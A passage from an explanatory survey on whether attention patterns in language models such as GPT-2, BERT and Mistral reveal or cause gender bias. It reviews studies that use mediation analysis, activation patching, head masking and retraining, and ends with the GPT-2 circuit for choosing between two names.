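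Swapping only the pronouns can make even an ordinary biography slightly odd, because its other signs of gender remain and may clash with the new pronouns. Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *Intervention Lens*, changed the gender in a model's internal representation of a biography and then converted the result back into text. A male lawyer named Barry Wax became "Ms. Wax", whose practice now included family law. The conversion also introduces errors unrelated to gender, but the changes across thousands of biographies showed that the representation links gender to more than names and pronouns.

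"He" and "she" also differ in how often they occur, and two names can differ in their number of tokens. *EQUITRIAGE* includes a swap that changes the name but not the gender, replacing "Keisha" with "Aaliyah", another Black female name. If an attention weight changes as much between two female names as between a female and a male name, the change is probably not due to gender.

### One head among hundreds

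A researcher who checks every head and reports the one with the largest difference will overestimate that head's effect. Suppose that gender affects none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, and that each measured difference has a standard error of 0.01. If the heads vary independently, the largest difference will still average about 0.026. In a model with 1,024 heads, it will average about 0.032, because there are more heads to choose from.

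A stricter significance threshold reduces false discoveries but doesn't correct the estimated size of the effect. To correct it, a researcher can choose the head using half of the sentences and measure the effect on the other half. The halves should use different occupations and sentence templates, since a head that responds only to one template will otherwise show a difference in both.

### Attention and output at different stages of training

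A difference in attention that survives these controls may still have little to do with the model's output. The three models in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* can be compared because they are successive stages of one model. Llama 2 became TowerBase through further training on text in several languages, and TowerBase became TowerInstruct through training to follow translation instructions. To measure each model's default gender, Manna and colleagues replaced "he" and "she" with "they" in the English sentences and counted how often the Italian profession was masculine.

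| Measure | Llama 2 | TowerBase | TowerInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the female pronoun, head 15-10 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| The same, from the sentence's other profession | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Pairs with both sentences correct | 13.1% | 12.3% | 36.7% |
| Female professionals translated correctly | 23.3% | 22.6% | 52.0% |
| Masculine forms when the English has "they" | 85.3% | 85.6% | 75.2% |

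The second row controls for the word itself. The head attends to the female pronoun when the model translates the profession the pronoun refers to, but hardly at all when the model translates the other profession. So the head seems to track whom the pronoun refers to. If more attention here indicated anything about bias, it would indicate less bias.

Yet the translations improved only after instruction training, whereas attention rose most at the earlier stage. Manna and colleagues suggest that the earlier stage taught the model to pick up the pronoun and the later stage taught it to use that information. Alternatively, this head may matter little for the output, and instruction training may have changed something else. The attention evidence, which Manna and colleagues describe as correlational, cannot distinguish between these explanations.

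The attention figures come from the 195 correctly translated pairs, only about 12% of the 1,584. They don't cover the pairs that TowerBase got wrong. If the weight on the pronoun was just as high in those pairs, the model attended to the pronoun and still produced the wrong gender.

### From a difference to a "responsible" head

In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) infer from differences in attention which heads cause a bias. They used WinoBias, a set of sentences about 40 occupations whose stereotypes come from US labour statistics. In Mistral 7B, they recorded how often each head gave its highest attention to particular occupation–pronoun pairs, and compared correct with incorrect pairings. Two layers had by far the largest values.

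| Occupation and pronoun | Layer 0 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly male occupation, male pronoun | 0.130 | 0.053 |
| Mostly male occupation, female pronoun | 0.118 | 0.033 |
| Mostly female occupation, female pronoun | 0.101 | 0.031 |
| Mostly female occupation, male pronoun | 0.095 | 0.039 |

Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that specific heads are disproportionately responsible for the bias. But most of the variation in layer 0 is between occupations. Attention values are higher for mostly male occupations with either pronoun, by 0.026 on average, while a pronoun that fits the stereotype adds only 0.012 or 0.006. In layer 8, values are higher for male pronouns with both kinds of occupation. A pattern resembling a stereotype remains in the difference of differences, which is 0.018 in layer 0 and 0.012 in layer 8, but without standard errors we can't tell whether it exceeds chance.

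Layer 0 is also unlikely to be where a model links a pronoun to the person it refers to. Its heads compute attention before any information has moved between positions, so the weights can depend only on the words and the distance between them.

To support their conclusion, Sivakumar and colleagues replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring heads with average values. Replacing ten heads lowered their measure of bias in the output from 34% to 27%, but replacing twenty lowered it only to 31%. They don't report the effect of replacing ten randomly chosen heads, so we can't attribute the drop to how they chose the heads.

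They also found that attention hardly changed between a bare sentence and the same sentence inside a multiple-choice question, and suggest that this may be why the bias persists. But heads might behave similarly on the same sentence whether or not the bias persists. A better test would use their prompts with an added false statement that reversed the stereotypes, such as that all flutists are men. With these prompts, Mistral's biases changed direction (the correlation with its original biases was −0.56), so attention should also have changed if it explains the persistence. But they compared attention only for the ordinary prompts.

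Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) found a much closer connection between attention and output in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*. They gave three Qwen models questions with a stereotypical answer, an anti-stereotypical answer and an "unknown" option, which was always correct. For each head, they calculated a score from the log ratio of its attention to the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical words. The score was positive when the model chose the stereotypical answer, negative when it chose the anti-stereotypical one, and near zero when it chose "unknown".

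Pearman and colleagues think that certain clusters of heads are decisive in choosing the answer. But we would expect the same pattern from heads that, in any multiple-choice test, attend to whichever option the model is about to choose. Measuring the same heads on questions about capital cities would show whether they have anything to do with gender.

The connection also weakened when the models reasoned step by step before answering. Attention became more balanced overall, but the bias in the answers did not reliably shrink. On a scale where 0 means no preference for stereotypical answers over anti-stereotypical ones, bias fell from 0.66 to 0.42 in the smallest model, stayed at about 0.75 in a larger one, and rose from 0.35 to 0.70 in QwQ, a model trained for reasoning.

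### Do internal measures predict biased output?

Researchers have studied this question for longer with other internal measures, mainly associations between word vectors. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), on which SEAT is based, with bias in finished applications. They found positive correlations only in very restricted settings, and in many cases found a negative correlation or none. They advised against relying on such tests to measure a model's bias.

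The two kinds of test correlated poorly partly because they measured different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison with word lists drawn from the application tests. The correlations were then moderate to high for working out whom a pronoun refers to, but still weak or absent for detecting hate speech.

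A correlation between an internal measure and biased output may also depend on the sentences used to calculate it. Orgad and Belinkov report in *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) that an internal measure which had correlated strongly with biased output explained only 2.5% of the variation in the output measure when they calculated it on a different dataset. Attention differences could be just as sensitive, since a head's weights depend on the sentence.

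For newer models, the evidence is mixed but more favourable. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) notes that some studies find weak correlations after fine-tuning (further training on a particular task), while others find stronger ones when people adapt a model through prompts. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) measured how strongly the gender in a model's vectors for first names correlates with the probability the model gives each occupation. Across occupations, this measure had a rank correlation with biased behaviour of 0.61 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.76 in Mistral-7B. Although the measure is only partly internal, because it uses the model's own output probabilities, it missed the bias for "nurse" and "journalist" and wrongly indicated one for "physician" and "accountant".

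Sivakumar and colleagues report correlations of at least 0.94 between "intrinsic" and prompted gender bias. They use "intrinsic bias" to mean bias in the model's choice of words without a task prompt, so they compared two kinds of output. The correlations therefore don't settle what a difference in attention shows about bias.

A model's output can also change without a matching change in the internal measure. Gupta and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on text with swapped genders and modified its training targets. They then had it continue sentences about professions, counted the texts that leaned towards each gender, and divided the smaller count by the larger, so that 1 means perfect balance. The average ratio rose from 0.56 to 0.88. But of three association tests on the model's vectors, one improved slightly and two got worse (from −0.14 to 0.33 and from −0.04 to 0.27, where 0 means no association).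 A classifier built on the model was also no fairer, as the average gap between men and women in how often it correctly identified their profession was 0.106 before and 0.107 after.

All these studies used vectors or probabilities, so they don't measure how well attention predicts biased output. To show that attention predicts it, a researcher would have to check whether the attention difference rises and falls with bias in the output across many occupations or models, using sentences that weren't used to choose the heads.

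### Equal attention, unequal output

A head can give "she" and "he" the same weight and still affect the output differently, because their value vectors differ. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.2 to "she" in one sentence and to "he" in another. If the vector for "she" would raise the logit of "nurse" by 1 at full weight and the vector for "he" would lower it by 1, the head adds 0.2 to the logit in the first sentence and subtracts 0.2 in the second, a difference of 0.4.

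The three translation models still chose masculine forms 75% to 86% of the time in the sentences with "they", which have no gendered word to attend to. Comparing attention to "he" and "she" therefore cannot detect this default.

An average over heads can also hide a difference if some heads favour "she" and others "he". Detecting small effects takes many pairs. A test with 500 pairs would miss a true effect of 0.09 standard deviations about half the time, and the effects that Yang and colleagues found were only slightly larger.

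Pearman and colleagues looked for bias in the residual stream as well as in the attention weights. They trained small networks to predict from a layer's vectors whether the model would choose the stereotypical, anti-stereotypical or "unknown" answer. Except in some of the earliest layers, most of these networks predicted the choice well, including in layers where the heads showed little biased attention. So a layer with little biased attention can still carry information about a biased answer, though this doesn't prove that the model uses that information. The vectors also came from the model's written reasoning, so the networks may partly have detected an answer that the text had already revealed.

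## Do the attention differences cause the biased output?

A difference in attention between "she" and "he" contributes to biased output only if changing the attention weights alone would change the output. Experimenters can test this by recording the weights from the sentence with "he" and inserting them while the model processes the sentence with "she". Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) did this with GPT-2 in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*.

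Causal mediation analysis comes from the study of treatments and their outcomes. In an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a drug gives some patients a headache, they take aspirin for it, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug acts on the disease both directly and through the aspirin, which is the mediator. To separate the two effects, a doctor would need to know how patients on the drug would fare if they took only the aspirin they would have taken without the drug, which no trial can observe. But with a language model, researchers can rerun the same sentence and overwrite any internal value, so they can calculate each effect instead of estimating it.

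### Total, direct and indirect effects

Vig and colleagues measure bias as a ratio of two probabilities, where $u$ is the prompt:

$$y(u) = \frac{p(\text{anti-stereotypical continuation} \mid u)}{p(\text{stereotypical continuation} \mid u)}$$

In their example, the model continues "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4% of the time, so the ratio is 3.1/22.4, or about 0.14. A ratio of 1 would mean no preference. When they replace "nurse" with "man", the probabilities become 31.5% for "he" and 2.4% for "she", and the ratio rises to 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

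That number measures more than stereotyping, because the word "man" itself determines which pronoun to use. Suppose a model had no stereotype about nurses and gave "he" and "she" equal probability after "The nurse said that". If the ratio after "The man said that" were still 13.1, the total effect would be 12.1.

To separate the routes, let $y_0$ be the ratio for the original text and $y_1$ the ratio for the changed text. The mediator $z$, for example one attention head, has the value $z_0$ in the original run and $z_1$ in the changed run. Averaged over all prompts, the three effects are

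$$\text{total} = \mathbb{E}_u\!\left[\frac{y_1}{y_0} - 1\right], \qquad \text{direct} = \mathbb{E}_u\!\left[\frac{y_{1,\,z_0}}{y_0} - 1\right], \qquad \text{indirect} = \mathbb{E}_u\!\left[\frac{y_{0,\,z_1}}{y_0} - 1\right]$$

To measure the direct effect, the experimenter changes the text but holds the mediator at its original value. To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter keeps the original text and changes only the mediator, setting it to the value it would have with the other text. This is activation patching with a particular way of scoring the result.

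Suppose the ratio is 0.50 for the original text and 0.70 for the changed text. The total effect is the relative increase, 0.40. If inserting the changed run's value of $z$ into the original run raises the ratio to 0.65, the indirect effect is 0.30. If running the changed text with the original value of $z$ gives a ratio of 0.56, the direct effect is only 0.12, so most of the change passes through $z$.

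### Inserting the weights for "he" into a sentence with "she"

To study attention weights, Vig and colleagues used prompts that end in a pronoun, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The stereotypical continuation is "was caring", which implies that "she" is the nurse. The anti-stereotypical one is "was screaming", which implies that "she" is the farmer. The ratio compares the probabilities of these two phrases. The intervention changes "she" to "he". Since both people could be of either gender, this change should not affect which person a model without stereotypes links the pronoun to.

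As in Vig's earlier comparison of "She" and "He", the two runs are identical before the pronoun. Inserting the weights for "he" therefore changes how much the pronoun's position reads from each word, but not the vectors it reads.

Most of the prompts came from WinoBias. The table shows the total effects for GPT-2 models of different sizes. Vig and colleagues mainly report results for a filtered set, from which they removed all prompts with a negative total effect and, among those with a positive effect, the quarter with the smallest effects.

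| Model | Layers × heads per layer | Total effect, all 160 sentences | Total effect, filtered | Sentences left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 6 × 12 | 0.012 | 0.118 | 61 |
| GPT-2 small | 12 × 12 | 0.115 | 0.249 | 87 |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 × 16 | 0.474 | 0.774 | 99 |
| GPT-2 large | 36 × 20 | 0.427 | 0.751 | 94 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 × 25 | 0.660 | 1.049 | 101 |

The effect mostly grows with the size of the model. Changing "she" to "he" raises the ratio by an average of 11.5% in GPT-2 small and 66% in GPT-2 XL. Vig and colleagues think larger models imitate their training text, including its biases, more accurately.

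The filtered figures exaggerate the effect, because a set without negative values has a positive average even if the pronoun makes no consistent difference. GPT-2 small with random weights still scores 0.07. Based on the number of sentences left, about 81 of 160 had a positive effect before filtering for DistilGPT-2, which is what chance would produce, and about 135 did for GPT-2 XL. The larger models clearly respond to the pronoun in the stereotypical direction, but there is little effect to explain in DistilGPT-2.

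The size of the effect also correlated only weakly, between 0.17 and 0.26, with how differently the two occupations are stereotyped according to US labour statistics. Vig and colleagues suggest that the sentences may be too few or too complex for a clearer relationship to appear.

### Ten heads out of 144

Vig and colleagues first inserted the other run's attention weights into one head at a time. In GPT-2 small, a few heads in the middle layers had much larger indirect effects than the rest, a pattern that did not appear in the model with random weights. They then built a set of heads by repeatedly adding the one that most increased the joint effect. Ten heads matched the effect of inserting the attention weights into all 144, and the first six were all in layers 4 and 5. On WinoBias, DistilGPT-2, GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large also needed only 6% to 8% of their heads to match the full effect.

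Many of the other 134 heads reduce the effect, so the result for all 144 combines the effects of heads that strengthen the stereotypical reading and heads that weaken it. Picking the best heads for a given set of sentences also favours heads that do well on those sentences by chance. But the strongest heads overlapped substantially between versions of the data, so chance is unlikely to explain why the effect is concentrated in a few heads.

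When Vig and colleagues inserted the weights into all heads together, the indirect effect was larger than the direct effect in every GPT-2 model except DistilGPT-2. So in those models, most of the pronoun's influence on the continuation of these sentences passes through the attention weights. The rest takes other routes. For example, the vector for "he" may make "was caring" less likely regardless of which occupations the sentence mentions.

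The bias may not originate in the heads that carry it, since the vector at "nurse" may already mark the word as female. Another experiment by Vig and colleagues fits this explanation. They changed "nurse" to "man" in prompts like "The nurse said that" and copied the values of individual neurons from one run to the other. In GPT-2, the neurons with the strongest effects were in the word embeddings and the first layer.

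Vig and colleagues found the same concentration in a few heads in Transformer-XL and XLNet, two other models that predict text from left to right. The results for BERT-style models varied with the scoring method. These models fill in hidden words, so there is no one obvious way to calculate the probability of a two-word continuation, and the researchers tried six. In BERT-large, the effect was concentrated in a few heads under one method and spread out under another. The total effect ranged from 0.30 to 0.95, depending on the method. Anyone claiming that a few heads mediate gender bias in BERT would need a reason to prefer one of these methods.

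### What the strongest heads attend to

The three heads of GPT-2 small with the largest indirect effects on WinoBias have quite different attention patterns. Head 5-10, which Vig had picked out by eye a year earlier, attends to the person who fits the pronoun's stereotype. Head 5-8 attends to the words after that person, and head 4-6 attends to the person who does not fit the stereotype.

Someone looking through attention maps for the source of the bias would probably notice head 5-10, and the intervention shows that this head does contribute to the bias. They would probably ignore head 5-8, because it attends from the pronoun to words such as "examined the". But earlier layers can copy information about the nurse to those positions.

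Head 4-6 would be the most misleading on an attention map. Its attention from "she" to "farmer" looks like evidence against a stereotype, but the way its weights change with the pronoun pushes the output in the stereotypical direction. The map doesn't show how this happens. The head's output may count against the person it attends to, like the heads in GPT-2 small that lower the probability of a name they attend to.

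Reading attention maps by eye works even less well in the largest model, GPT-2 XL. On the same example sentence, its three strongest heads all attend mainly to words that come after "nurse" or "farmer" rather than to those words themselves. Someone looking for heads that link a pronoun to an occupation would miss all three. Vig and colleagues replaced all the weights of a head, rather than a single weight between two words, because attention often lands on neighbouring words.

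### Mixed runs, and genders the ratio leaves out

Each inserted weight comes from a real run of the same model, which avoids Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to weights chosen by a search. But when one head has its weights for "he" while the pronoun's vector and the weights of all other heads in the layer are still those for "she", the model is in a state that no ordinary sentence produces. It could behave differently there than on real text.

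Vig and colleagues give some evidence that this distortion is small. They put a head's weights for "he" into the run with "she", and vice versa, and compared the sizes of the two effects. If the text and the weights interacted strongly, the sizes would differ. Across all heads and sentences, a line fitted to the pairs of effects had a slope of 1.04 and explained 78% of the variation. So changing a head's weights has nearly the same effect whichever pronoun is in the text.

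This also helps explain why the direct and indirect effects roughly add up to the total. Vig and colleagues call this surprising in a non-linear model, but it is less surprising when the effects are small. If attention multiplied the ratio by 1.15 and the other routes multiplied it by 1.08, the total effect would be 0.242, close to the 0.23 from adding 0.15 and 0.08.

Other heads might also compensate for the change, as backup heads do after an ablation. If compensation were common, changing all heads together would have a much larger effect than the sum of their individual effects. The two figures differed by at most 11.3% for attention heads, so the individual effects are a reasonable guide to what the heads do together, at least on average. The difference was much larger for neurons. In GPT-2 small, the individual effects added up to 4.0, while changing all neurons together had an effect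 of 112.3, so neurons with small individual effects can still have a large effect together.

The bias ratio compares only two continuations, which tie each person to "he" or "she". For prompts like "The nurse said that", Vig and colleagues also tried "they", replacing the profession with "person". The models gave "they" a low probability after every profession. Some of that probability must come from the plural "they", as in "The accountant said that they need to pay taxes", where "they" may mean the clients. Vig and colleagues conclude that the models had not learned the singular "they", at least for these prompts.

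### Debiased models

If a few heads carry much of the bias, a training method that reduces the bias might change those heads. In *What Changed?*, Jeoung and Diesner (2022) applied mediation analysis to several versions of GPT-2 small. One was trained further on text with its gendered words swapped, and another with more dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. They also trained versions of the model to detect toxic comments.

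The three strongest heads were in layer 0 in the original model, in layers 1 and 5 after training on swapped text, and in layer 10 after training on toxic comments alone. Jeoung and Diesner conclude that debiasing and further training may change how attention heads behave.

The result for the original model casts doubt on this conclusion because it differs from that of Vig and colleagues, who studied the same model, also with sentences from WinoBias, and found the strongest heads in layers 4 and 5. If two analyses of one unchanged model can disagree this much, a similar difference between two versions of it may not be due to the training. The published effect sizes are another reason for caution. For the original model, Jeoung and Diesner report a total effect of 2.9 over all professions, but 4.0 for stereotypically male ones and 30.2 for stereotypically female ones. An average should not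 be lower than the values for both of its main groups.

In the version trained on swapped text, head 5-10, their example of a changed head, is again among the strongest. They gave this version the prompt "The driver transported the housekeeper to job because", followed by "she" or "he". The weight on "keeper", the second part of "housekeeper", was about 0.5 from "she" and about 0.2 from "he". This is the pattern one would expect from a stereotype, even though this version was trained against stereotypes.

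The training may also have removed little bias. On CrowS-Pairs, a test that pairs more stereotypical sentences with less stereotypical ones, the original model preferred the more stereotypical sentence in 56.9% of pairs, and the version trained on swapped text did so in 55.0%. The version with more dropout scored slightly worse than the original, at 57.6%. On one of the association tests, the score rose from −0.02 to 0.86 after training on swapped text. Without a clear drop in bias, we can't tell from the changed heads which ones matter for reducing it.

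Yang and colleagues applied their own measure, the gradient of the SEAT score, to BERT models that other researchers had debiased in four ways. These models had fewer heads with a positive gradient than the original model. But in three of the four, some heads that had strongly counteracted the measured association now contributed to it.

### Retraining the heads that the methods find

Researchers can test whether they have found the heads that cause the bias by retraining only those heads and seeing whether the bias falls. Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-2 small in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, after comparing three ways of finding the heads. They used 5,083 prompts such as "The nurse said that", each with a counterpart in which "man" or "woman" replaces the profession.

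Their first method was mediation analysis, from which they took the ten heads with the largest individual effects. The second, automated circuit discovery, tests the connections between components one after another and discards those that hardly affect the task. The third was their own. It addresses a problem with choosing heads one at a time, which is that the ten best individual heads may not be the best ten together. GPT-2 small has about 770 trillion possible sets of ten heads, too many to test, so Chintam and colleagues trained a mask instead. Each head $i$ gets a number $m_i$ between 0 and 1 that mixes its ordinary output $h_i$ with its output $\tilde{h}_i$ from the other prompt:

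$$h_i' = (1 - m_i)\, h_i + m_i\, \tilde{h}_i$$

Training adjusts all 144 numbers at once. It rewards masks that shift the prediction from the stereotypical pronoun to the other one and penalises masks that use many heads or change the model's other predictions.

Five heads were in the top ten of all three methods, so the results depend only partly on the choice of method. But almost all the heads were in the last layers, whereas Vig and colleagues found theirs in the middle layers. Chintam and colleagues attribute this difference to their prompts, which, unlike the WinoBias sentences Vig and colleagues used, don't test whom a pronoun refers to.

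A second difference, which could matter as much, is that Vig and colleagues inserted attention weights, while Chintam and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs. When "man" replaces "nurse", the vector at that position changes, so a head can pass on different information about gender even if its weight on the word stays the same. Only replacing the output detects such a head. The finding about the late heads is therefore evidence about which heads carry information about gender to the prediction, but not about differences in attention.

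Chintam and colleagues then trained parts of the model further on real sentences with equal numbers of male and female pronouns. Each of the three bias scores in the table is the share of cases in which the model prefers the stereotypical version, so 0.50 means no preference. Lower perplexity is better.

| Part of GPT-2 small that was retrained | Perplexity | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | Profession prompts |
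|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.69 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Whole model | 34.16 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Attention in the last four layers | 26.67 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Ten heads from mediation analysis | 27.62 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Ten heads from the trained mask | 27.84 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Ten random heads that no method had found | 27.72 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.83 |

On CrowS-Pairs, retraining the heads found by either method significantly reduced the bias, while retraining random heads had no effect. On WinoBias, retraining random heads worked slightly better than retraining the heads found by either method, although none of these three changes was significant. Retraining the attention in the last four layers worked best on WinoBias, and it also damaged the model's general predictions less than retraining any set of ten heads did.

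Finding the heads that carry a bias in one kind of sentence gives only limited help in removing it from another. Chintam and colleagues warn that heads found with a few fixed templates may not be responsible for other forms of gender bias. They also cite Hase and colleagues, who found that locating where a model stores a fact does not predict where editing the fact will succeed. Similarly, a head that passes on a stereotype may not be the best place to correct it.

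### Masking heads in BERT

Yang and colleagues took a simpler approach and switched off some of the BERT heads whose SEAT gradients they had calculated. They then measured how this affected the model's SEAT score and its pseudo-perplexity, a version of perplexity for models that fill in hidden words.

| Heads switched off | SEAT score | Pseudo-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 4.09 |
| The three with the highest gradients | 1.21 | 4.16 |
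| The three with the most negative gradients | 1.39 | 4.20 |
| Three random heads | 1.36 | 4.13 |
| All 45 with positive gradients | 1.21 | 5.75 |
| 45 random heads | 1.46 | 5.80 |

Switching off three heads lowered the SEAT score by about 10% and hardly affected the language score. Also switching off the other 42 heads with positive gradients did not lower the SEAT score further and made the language score much worse. The gradient is evidently a poor predictor of the effect of a change as large as removing 45 heads at once.

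The drop in SEAT is also partly circular, because Yang and colleagues had chosen the heads by their influence on SEAT. To check this, they used a second measure based on the words BERT predicts. It asks how much more likely "she" becomes when a sentence ends in "emotional" than when the last word is hidden too, and subtracts the same quantity for "he":

$$\ln \frac{p(\text{she} \mid \text{"emotional" shown})}{p(\text{she} \mid \text{"emotional" hidden})} - \ln \frac{p(\text{he} \mid \text{"emotional" shown})}{p(\text{he} \mid \text{"emotional" hidden})}$$

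Switching off more heads did not consistently reduce the bias. For words about science and the arts, the bias was 0.97 in the full model, 0.99 with the top ten heads switched off, 0.33 with 40 and 0.62 with all 45. For mathematics and the arts, it fell from 1.23 to 0.71 with 15 heads switched off, but rose to 0.99 with 45. For careers and family, it stayed between 1.23 and 1.39 until switching off the last five heads raised it to 1.57, above the original value. Yang and colleagues conclude that the heads are responsible for encoding stereotypes. The second measure supports this for some topics and some numbers of heads, but they report no comparison with random heads on that measure, so we can't tell how much of the improvement depends on choosing these heads.

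Switching off a head removes both its attention pattern and its value vectors. The experiment therefore tests whether the heads contribute to the association, but not whether the attention differences that Yang and colleagues measured between "women" and "men" contribute to it. Inserting the attention weights from one sentence of a pair into the other, as Vig and colleagues did, would test that directly.

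### Larger models

Later studies of where models store bias often look beyond attention. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. According to this review, Cai and colleagues found that feed-forward blocks in the lower layers encode information relevant to gender bias and that attention in the upper layers uses it. Yu and Ananiadou reduced gender bias by editing individual neurons. In models given medical text, Ahsan and colleagues found that information about race was spread across the feed-forward blocks of the early and middle layers and was more scattered than information about gender. If Cai and colleagues are right, an attention difference in an upper layer helps produce the biased output, but its cause lies in feed-forward blocks in lower layers, which attention maps don't show.

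The experiment by Sivakumar and colleagues on Mistral 7B comes closer to testing whether a head's attention weights cause the biased output. Like the masking in BERT, though, it changes more than the weights, because it replaces the head's output.

Repeating the GPT-2 experiment on a model of that size would not be difficult. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads needs 1,024 single-head insertions per sentence, or about 164,000 short runs for 160 sentences. But some newer designs would need a different experiment. In a model with gates on its heads, inserting the weights for "he" while the gate keeps its value for "she" would transfer only part of what the head does differently. Most layers of Kimi K3 have no softmax weights to insert, so testing only the remaining layers could miss most of the ways a pronoun affects the answer.

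## What can attention patterns show about how a model reasons?

For a few simple tasks, researchers have traced which attention heads a model uses, and in what order, to get from a prompt to its answer. Many of their first hypotheses came from attention patterns, and later experiments showed which hypotheses were right and what they had missed.

### Heads that continue a repeated pattern

If a text contains "green lamp" and later "green" again, an induction head attends from the second "green" to "lamp" and makes "lamp" more likely as the next word. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that attends from each word to the one before it. That head writes information about "green" into the residual stream at "lamp", so the key at "lamp" matches the query at the second "green".

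Following Olsson and colleagues (2022), Wang and colleagues define an induction head as one that attends to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the logit of the token it attends to. To find such heads in GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues ran the model on 100 random tokens followed by an exact copy. A random sequence has no grammar or meaning, so a head that consistently attends to the right token in the first copy is very probably matching the repetition.

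This is about as clear as evidence from attention weights can be, but it establishes only the first property. The second depends on what the head passes on through its value and output matrices.

### A circuit for choosing between two names

A simple way to complete the earlier example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", is to find all the names, drop any that occur twice, and output the one that remains, "Mary". Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time. The average difference between the two logits was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model and task. The two figures are compatible if the lower one counts only sentences where the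 correct name had a higher logit than every other token in the vocabulary, not just the other name.

Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that do most of the work.

| Heads | Where they attend | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | From the last word to "Mary" | Copy "Mary" into the prediction |
| 2 negative name movers | From the last word to "Mary" | Make "Mary" less likely |
| 4 S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | From the last word to the second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
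| 3 duplicate-token heads | From the second "John" to the first | Mark "John" as a repeat |
| 4 induction heads | From the second "John" to the word after the first | Mark "John" as a repeat |
| 2 previous-token heads | From the word after the first "John" back to "John" | Let the induction heads find that word |
| 8 backup name movers | Varies | Mostly supply the name if the name movers are missing |

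The middle column comes from attention weights, while the right-hand column required other experiments. Most of these used a second set of prompts with three different names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to". These counterfactual prompts keep the grammar of the originals but remove the repetition that singles out one name.

The main method, path patching, is activation patching along selected routes. It replaces one head's output with the output it had for the three-name prompt, but lets the change reach only the component under study. Every other head in between keeps its original output. If the logit difference falls, the head's output to that component contributes to the task. Wang and colleagues started with the heads that affect the logits directly and worked backwards.

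Patching heads 9-6, 9-9 and 10-0 sharply lowered the logit difference. These heads, called name movers, give the correct name an average attention weight of 0.59. To check that they copy what they attend to, Wang and colleagues multiplied the vectors at many different names by each head's value and output matrices and then by the unembedding matrix. For all three heads, the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The attention weight on a name also correlated (above 0.81) with how strongly the head's output supported that name, so the usual way of reading an attention map is right for these heads.

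Some attention heads make the model less likely to predict the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues found two in GPT-2 small, heads 10-7 and 11-10, which they call negative name movers. Patching these heads raised the logit difference between the correct name and the other name in the sentence. With the sign of their output reversed, they pass a test of whether a head copies the name it attends to 98% of the time. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

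Four heads in layers 7 and 8 affect the answer through the name movers' queries. From the last word, they attend mainly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, so on an attention map they appear to support the wrong answer. But when Wang and colleagues patched the heads' effect on the queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The four heads therefore normally reduce the name movers' attention to the first "John".

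They do this with two kinds of information, namely which name to avoid and which position to avoid. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues ran the model on sentences with other names or with the names in a different order, and inserted the four heads' outputs from those runs into the original run. The results fit a simple sum:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, S_{\text{position}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{name}}$$

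Each $S$ is 1 if that kind of information is unchanged and −1 if it points to the other name, and $S_{\text{name}}$ is 0 for an unrelated name. When both are reversed, the formula predicts −3.30. The measured value was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" nearly as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". Position matters more than twice as much as the name itself, although the four heads pick up both kinds of information at the same word.

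The position information comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Replacing their outputs with those from sentences where the repeated name first appeared in a different position had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads. Using outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8%. So these heads pass on where "John" first appeared and almost nothing about which name it is, which can't be inferred from their attention weights. The induction heads attend to the word after the first "John", following the same pattern as on random tokens, but here the circuit uses their output to mark a repeated name instead of to predict that word.

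When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over their role. Before the ablation, four of the eight backup heads had behaved much like name movers, two had attended equally to both names, and one had attended mainly to "John". Head 10-7, which normally counts against the correct name, supported it afterward. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 learned to compensate because training with dropout randomly disabled parts of it.

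The 26 heads in the circuit keep 87% of the original logit difference when all other heads are ablated. But Wang and colleagues found sets of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the whole model very differently, so the circuit must lack some heads that the model can use.

The account did predict a new kind of error. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating the correct name as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added sentences such as "Mary had a good day", and the model then rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. They concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

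### Moving a head's output to another prompt

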